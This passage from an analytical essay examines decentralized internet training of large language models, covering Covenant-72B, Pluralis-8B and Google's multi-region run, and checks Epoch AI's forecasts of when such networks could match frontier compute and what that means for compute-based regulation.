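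Epoch thinks the losses are modest in practice. Its main example is INTELLECT-1, which scores about as well on Epoch's index of model capabilities as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. This is only one comparison, and INTELLECT-1 has almost seven times as many parameters, which makes it more expensive to use.

Long had gone further in July 2024, arguing that there was "no core technical blocker" to decentralized training. Long claimed that SWARM-type pipelines could already train models with trillions of parameters simply by adding more layers, but conceded that it isn't clear how well such deep models would perform. Long also argued that efficiency matters less than people assume, because users flock to the best model and a network with enough chips could tolerate wasting many of them. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this conclusion,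 since its stated goal is to build a decentralized competitor to the leading AI companies. The technical part of the argument has held up fairly well so far, but it shows only that no known obstacle is fundamental, not that a frontier run would work.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI was still training Covenant-72B when Epoch wrote. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the finished model has 72 billion parameters, seven times as many as INTELLECT-1, and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different participants contributed over the course of the run. Their internet connections may have been ordinary, but each participant used at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-center chips. An average of 16.9 participants contributed at a time, which means an average of about 135 chips or more were running at once.

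The nodes took 30 inner steps per round and compressed their updates much more than in Epoch's extrapolation. Each node sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each node used error feedback to retain what it left out, and this stored remainder shrank by 5% each round. Synchronization took an average of 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

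The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Each compressed update is about 16 gigabits, which would take over two minutes to upload. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. The numbers would roughly agree if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster. If they are in megabits, a round would need about 12 minutes of communication and the chips would be busy a little over 60% of the time, which is worse but still workable.

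Adding participants would make this harder, because each one downloads everyone else's update. Covenant AI capped the number of participants at 20. With 1,000, each participant's downloads would be about 50 times larger.

The model performs far better than earlier ones trained over the internet. Its performance is close to that of two similarly sized models trained on conventional clusters, K2 from the open-source project LLM360 and Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

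| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
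| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models differ in data, tokenizers, training recipes and number of tokens. Better data could be making up for losses from compression, and the two effects can't be separated using these scores. A controlled test would require training the same model on the same data in one cluster, which would be expensive at this size.

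Participation in the Covenant-72B run was lower than planned, so the team extended the training schedule. When progress stalled late in the run, they got it going again by making the outer steps smaller. Still, the run is good evidence for Epoch's view that compression could improve a lot. It used stronger compression than Epoch had assumed, on a much larger model than INTELLECT-1, and the resulting model was good.

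### Google's run across four regions

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also tested its own method over long distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. For a separate simulated run across eight data centers, the team estimated that the method would need 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism. In experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained with the method averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for those trained conventionally.

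Google also ran the conventional training, so its comparison is better controlled than Covenant AI's, though its models were smaller. The connections were 30 to 80 times faster than Epoch's home connection. Douillard describes that speed as relatively achievable over existing links between data centers. The Google run is therefore a fairly close precedent for a group of small data centers. Home users would still need the much heavier compression of Covenant-72B, or a way to split the model.

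## Can internet networks gather enough computing power to catch up?

If bandwidth permits much larger runs over the internet, their size depends on how many chips people contribute. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest internet pretraining runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and described them as about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs such as Grok 4's. That ratio is right for the top of the range, but INTELLECT-1, at the bottom, was about 8,000 times smaller than Grok 4's run.

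The largest of these runs was Consilience 40B, by the startup Nous Research. Lidin and colleagues list its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, which gives 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP and a gap of about 1,700 times. The run also made poor use of that compute, as the model scored 24.2% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing earns about 25%.

The largest active network Epoch found was Templar, which Covenant AI was then using to train Covenant-72B. Epoch put Templar's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

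The published details of the Covenant-72B run imply a much lower speed. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and took 30 steps per round. An average of 16.9 participants counted toward each round, which lasted about 21 minutes:

- 192 × 2,048 × 30 × 16.9 = 200 million tokens per round
- 6 × 72 billion parameters × 200 million tokens = 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per round
- 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP / 1,270 seconds = 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

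By this measure the gap was about 4,400, not 300. Epoch doesn't explain its figure of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but it is close to the peak speed of all the chips on the network. An average of 24.4 participants were active at a time, with at least eight B200 chips each, and a B200 can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. The figure for Fairwater assumes that the chips reach only 30% of their peak.

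Epoch's own forecast fits the lower number better. Epoch says networks could grow 30-fold by matching a volunteer project that reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which implies that they start at about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

### When the trends would meet

Internet runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year by Epoch's estimate, while frontier runs have grown about 5 times a year. If both trends continue, internet runs gain on the frontier by a factor of 4 each year. The time to catch up is

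t = log(gap) / log(g / 5)

where g is the yearly growth of internet runs. Epoch's answer is five and a half years, or mid-2031. That corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. With the 1,000-fold gap that Epoch states, the answer is five years, at the very end of 2030.

| Yearly growth of internet runs | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 2,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.0 | 5.5 |
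| 14 times | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 times | 10 | 11 |
| 5 times | never | never |

The catch-up date is very sensitive to the growth rate. Halving the rate from 20 to 10 times a year doubles the wait, and at 5 times a year the gap stays the same. The figure of 20 is also a little uncertain, because a 600,000-fold increase works out to 20 times a year over about four and a half years but 14 times a year over five.

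These dates are when the networks would have equal compute, which may not produce equally good models. If using 10,000 nodes wastes five-sixths of the compute, as Epoch estimates, the networks would need another 1.3 years at the fastest rate to make up the loss.

The extrapolation is hard to take literally, because both kinds of run would use about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2031, 17 times the largest run that Epoch thought feasible for anyone by 2030. At least one of the trends has to slow down before then.

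### How large the networks could get

Epoch therefore looked for a ceiling, using three comparisons.

Epoch put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, meaning that together they were as fast as that many of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The largest data center at the time had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so a network could match it with less than 2% of the total. Enough hardware exists, but it is unclear how much of it is available. Epoch suggests that a significant fraction could be idle for long periods but doesn't estimate how much, and owners of spare chips can also rent them to someone else.

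Folding@home is better evidence of what people will actually contribute. Its volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move, and at the project's peak they provided 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4. This assumes that the project holds its peak for all 100 days and loses no time to communication. Protein simulations can run as separate jobs, but nodes training one model have to keep exchanging updates. At 30% of the peak speed, the run would total 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

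Bitcoin gives the highest estimate. Epoch estimates that its miners own about $30 billion of equipment, based on one mining company's costs and the speed of the whole network. The same money would buy an AI data center of roughly a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin mining hardware can't be used for training, so the comparison is only about money. It does show that strangers will invest tens of billions of dollars in a shared network if it pays them. But Bitcoin pays miners in new coins, whether or not anyone wants the results of their calculations. A training network would have to sell access to its models or issue a currency that people want to hold.

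From the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons, Epoch infers that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster. With longer runs, they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch says the current growth could therefore last 3 to 6 years, but this doesn't follow from its numbers:

- log(50) / log(20) = 1.3 years
- log(5,000) / log(20) = 2.8 years

The figure of 3 to 6 years would be right if the networks' computing power grew fourfold each year, which gives 2.8 and 6.1 years. The networks gain on the frontier fourfold each year, so Epoch probably used this relative rate where it needed the networks' own growth rate. Epoch had not corrected the article as of June 2026.

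Correcting this strengthens Epoch's conclusion. At the current growth rate, the networks would reach the ceiling between spring 2027 and autumn 2028. Even in the Bitcoin case, frontier runs would by then have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if their trend continued, 16 times what the networks could manage.

### What happened in 2026

Twentyfold growth from the top of Epoch's range would have produced an internet training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. The largest publicly known completed run is still Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of that.

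| Run | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² |
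| Orion-100B | mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

The gap to the frontier has probably widened. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but companies rarely publish how much compute they use. If the frontier has kept growing 5 times a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, it is now at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

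The most ambitious plan for 2026 came from Bittensor, the network that had produced Covenant-72B. Bittensor is a blockchain that pays participants in its own currency, TAO, and divides its work among "subnets". According to BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, subnet 3 planned to train a trillion-parameter model in mid-to-late May. BlockEden sells blockchain infrastructure, but it was skeptical of the plan, calling it a research-grade challenge with "a marketing-grade deadline".

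The deadline looks impossible to meet with a conventional run. Under the Chinchilla rule, training a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token requires 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 54 years at the speed of the Covenant-72B run. A mixture-of-experts model or a much shorter run would need less compute.

By then the subnet had also lost its developers. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor on 10 April, sold about $10 million of TAO and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network centrally. TAO lost at least a fifth of its value. Such a crash reduces what a project can offer participants when it pays for computing power in its own currency.

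Steeves rebuilt the subnet as a contest, so participants no longer pool their chips in a single run. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* explains that they submit versions of the same model, and the one with the lowest error on 10,000 samples receives all the subnet's rewards until another beats it. The contest began with a 0.9-billion-parameter model and has since produced one with 10 billion, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The next steps were a 24-billion-parameter design, described in TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*, and one with 110 billion. In August 2026, greyAll's model page *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* said that the 110-billion-parameter model still had random weights, so its training had not begun. There is no public sign of a completed trillion-parameter run.

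#### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B gives a better idea of how many people would join a run with ordinary hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis and 330 outside nodes trained it between 14 May and 23 June 2026. The system splits the model into seven stages, so each node holds only one. Pluralis restricted outsiders to gaming and workstation cards, plus one comparable data-center card, to show that the method doesn't depend on expensive chips.

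The run went well technically. For a given peak chip speed, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster, and it coped with nodes joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. When many nodes left at once around step 40,000, the error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. The final error was only slightly higher than in a shorter reference run on a dedicated cluster. But the reference run used the same compression, so this comparison doesn't show how much the compression affected the error.

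Pluralis admitted at most 60 outside nodes at a time, and only 208 of the 612 clients that applied (counted by internet address) got in. The typical successful client waited almost six hours. This suggests that the system's capacity limited the run more than a lack of volunteers did.

The outside nodes had an average peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Even if each of the 612 clients had contributed two of them at once, their combined peak would have been nearly 3,000 times lower than Fairwater Atlanta's.

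Much of the computing power also came from Pluralis itself. On 19 May, just before most of the outsiders joined, a Pluralis dashboard showed the company's share as 92%. That figure is too high for the run as a whole. In the steady phase, Pluralis ran all 24 nodes in the first and last stages and 4 in each of the five middle ones. If these 44 nodes were alike, they supplied about 56% of the peak speed. The run also depended on Pluralis because only its nodes averaged the parameters. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralized.

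Pluralis has increased its training compute quickly from a small base. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists Node0-7.5B, the run before Pluralis-8B, at 36.6 billion tokens, so Pluralis-8B used about 19 times as much compute eight months later. The next run, Pluralis-13B, used much less compute because it tested new software.

#### Larger models, shorter runs

Other projects have set records for model size but trained only briefly. The startup Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages and trained it on 48 A100 chips in five American data centers. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran about 65% as fast as on chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money. Renting the chips for that time would have cost only about $3,000 at the $1.25 per chip-hour that Cruz quotes. At its average speed, the run would have taken seven years to reach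 the 2 trillion tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model this size, even without pauses for synchronization.

Cruz argues that splitting the model makes participation cheaper. A Covenant-72B participant needed eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour. The 16 A100s that hold one copy of Orion-100B cost $20 an hour and can belong to 16 different people. This helps with recruiting participants, but it doesn't make training cheaper, because eight B200s have about 3.6 times the peak 16-bit speed of 16 A100s for 2.5 times the price.

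In a similar demonstration, the Bittensor project Chutes trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four nodes, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. Such tests show that large models can run on scattered hardware, but not that anyone can gather enough of it to finish training one.

Two pioneers of internet pretraining have meanwhile turned to other work. Nous Research used its network to fine-tune Hermes 4.3, a much smaller job than training a large model from scratch. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* says the company trained the model twice, once on 24 nodes of the network and once conventionally, to check that its method was ready for practical use. Prime Intellect went back to centralized training for INTELLECT-3 and also contributed to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model with 13 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens. Those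 figures imply 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, nearly three times that of Covenant-72B, so internet projects trail some small companies as well as the frontier.

### What this means for regulation

Epoch AI expects rules enforced through large data centers to cover fewer models as internet training runs grow, but those runs are still small. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times what Covenant-72B took. If internet runs had followed Epoch's trend, one of them would be reaching that threshold about now. A network running at Folding@home's peak speed could do twice that much computation in 100 days.

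Compute alone understates what these projects can build, because training methods and data improve. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, but used a little over half the compute. Epoch expects such gains, along with better chips, to keep internet projects from falling very far behind. These projects could also produce larger open models, which are hard to withdraw because anyone can download them.

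In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw an early run with 1.3 billion parameters as a hint that groups might one day pool hardware to train models, much as file-sharing communities formed around BitTorrent (Clark 2024, *Import AI 380*). By 2026 a group had done so with a far larger model, which *ImportAI 449* said would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was now a bit old-fashioned. A lag of two or three years would give governments some time to learn about a capability from frontier models before internet projects can reproduce it.

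Governance researchers have mostly treated undetectable training as a problem for the coming decade, and the runs of 2026 give little reason to expect it sooner. The projects are also quite visible. Pluralis publishes a live dashboard, checks every node before admitting it and can exclude one by declining to renew its credentials. A central body coordinated Pluralis-8B, so the run was distributed rather than decentralised by Kryś and colleagues' definition, and a regulator would know whom to contact.

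BlockEden reports that after Covenant AI left Bittensor, other participants restarted the company's three subnets from the open-source code, without a central operator. This suggests that a network can outlive the company that built it, though subnet 3 has yet to train another model as large as Covenant-72B.
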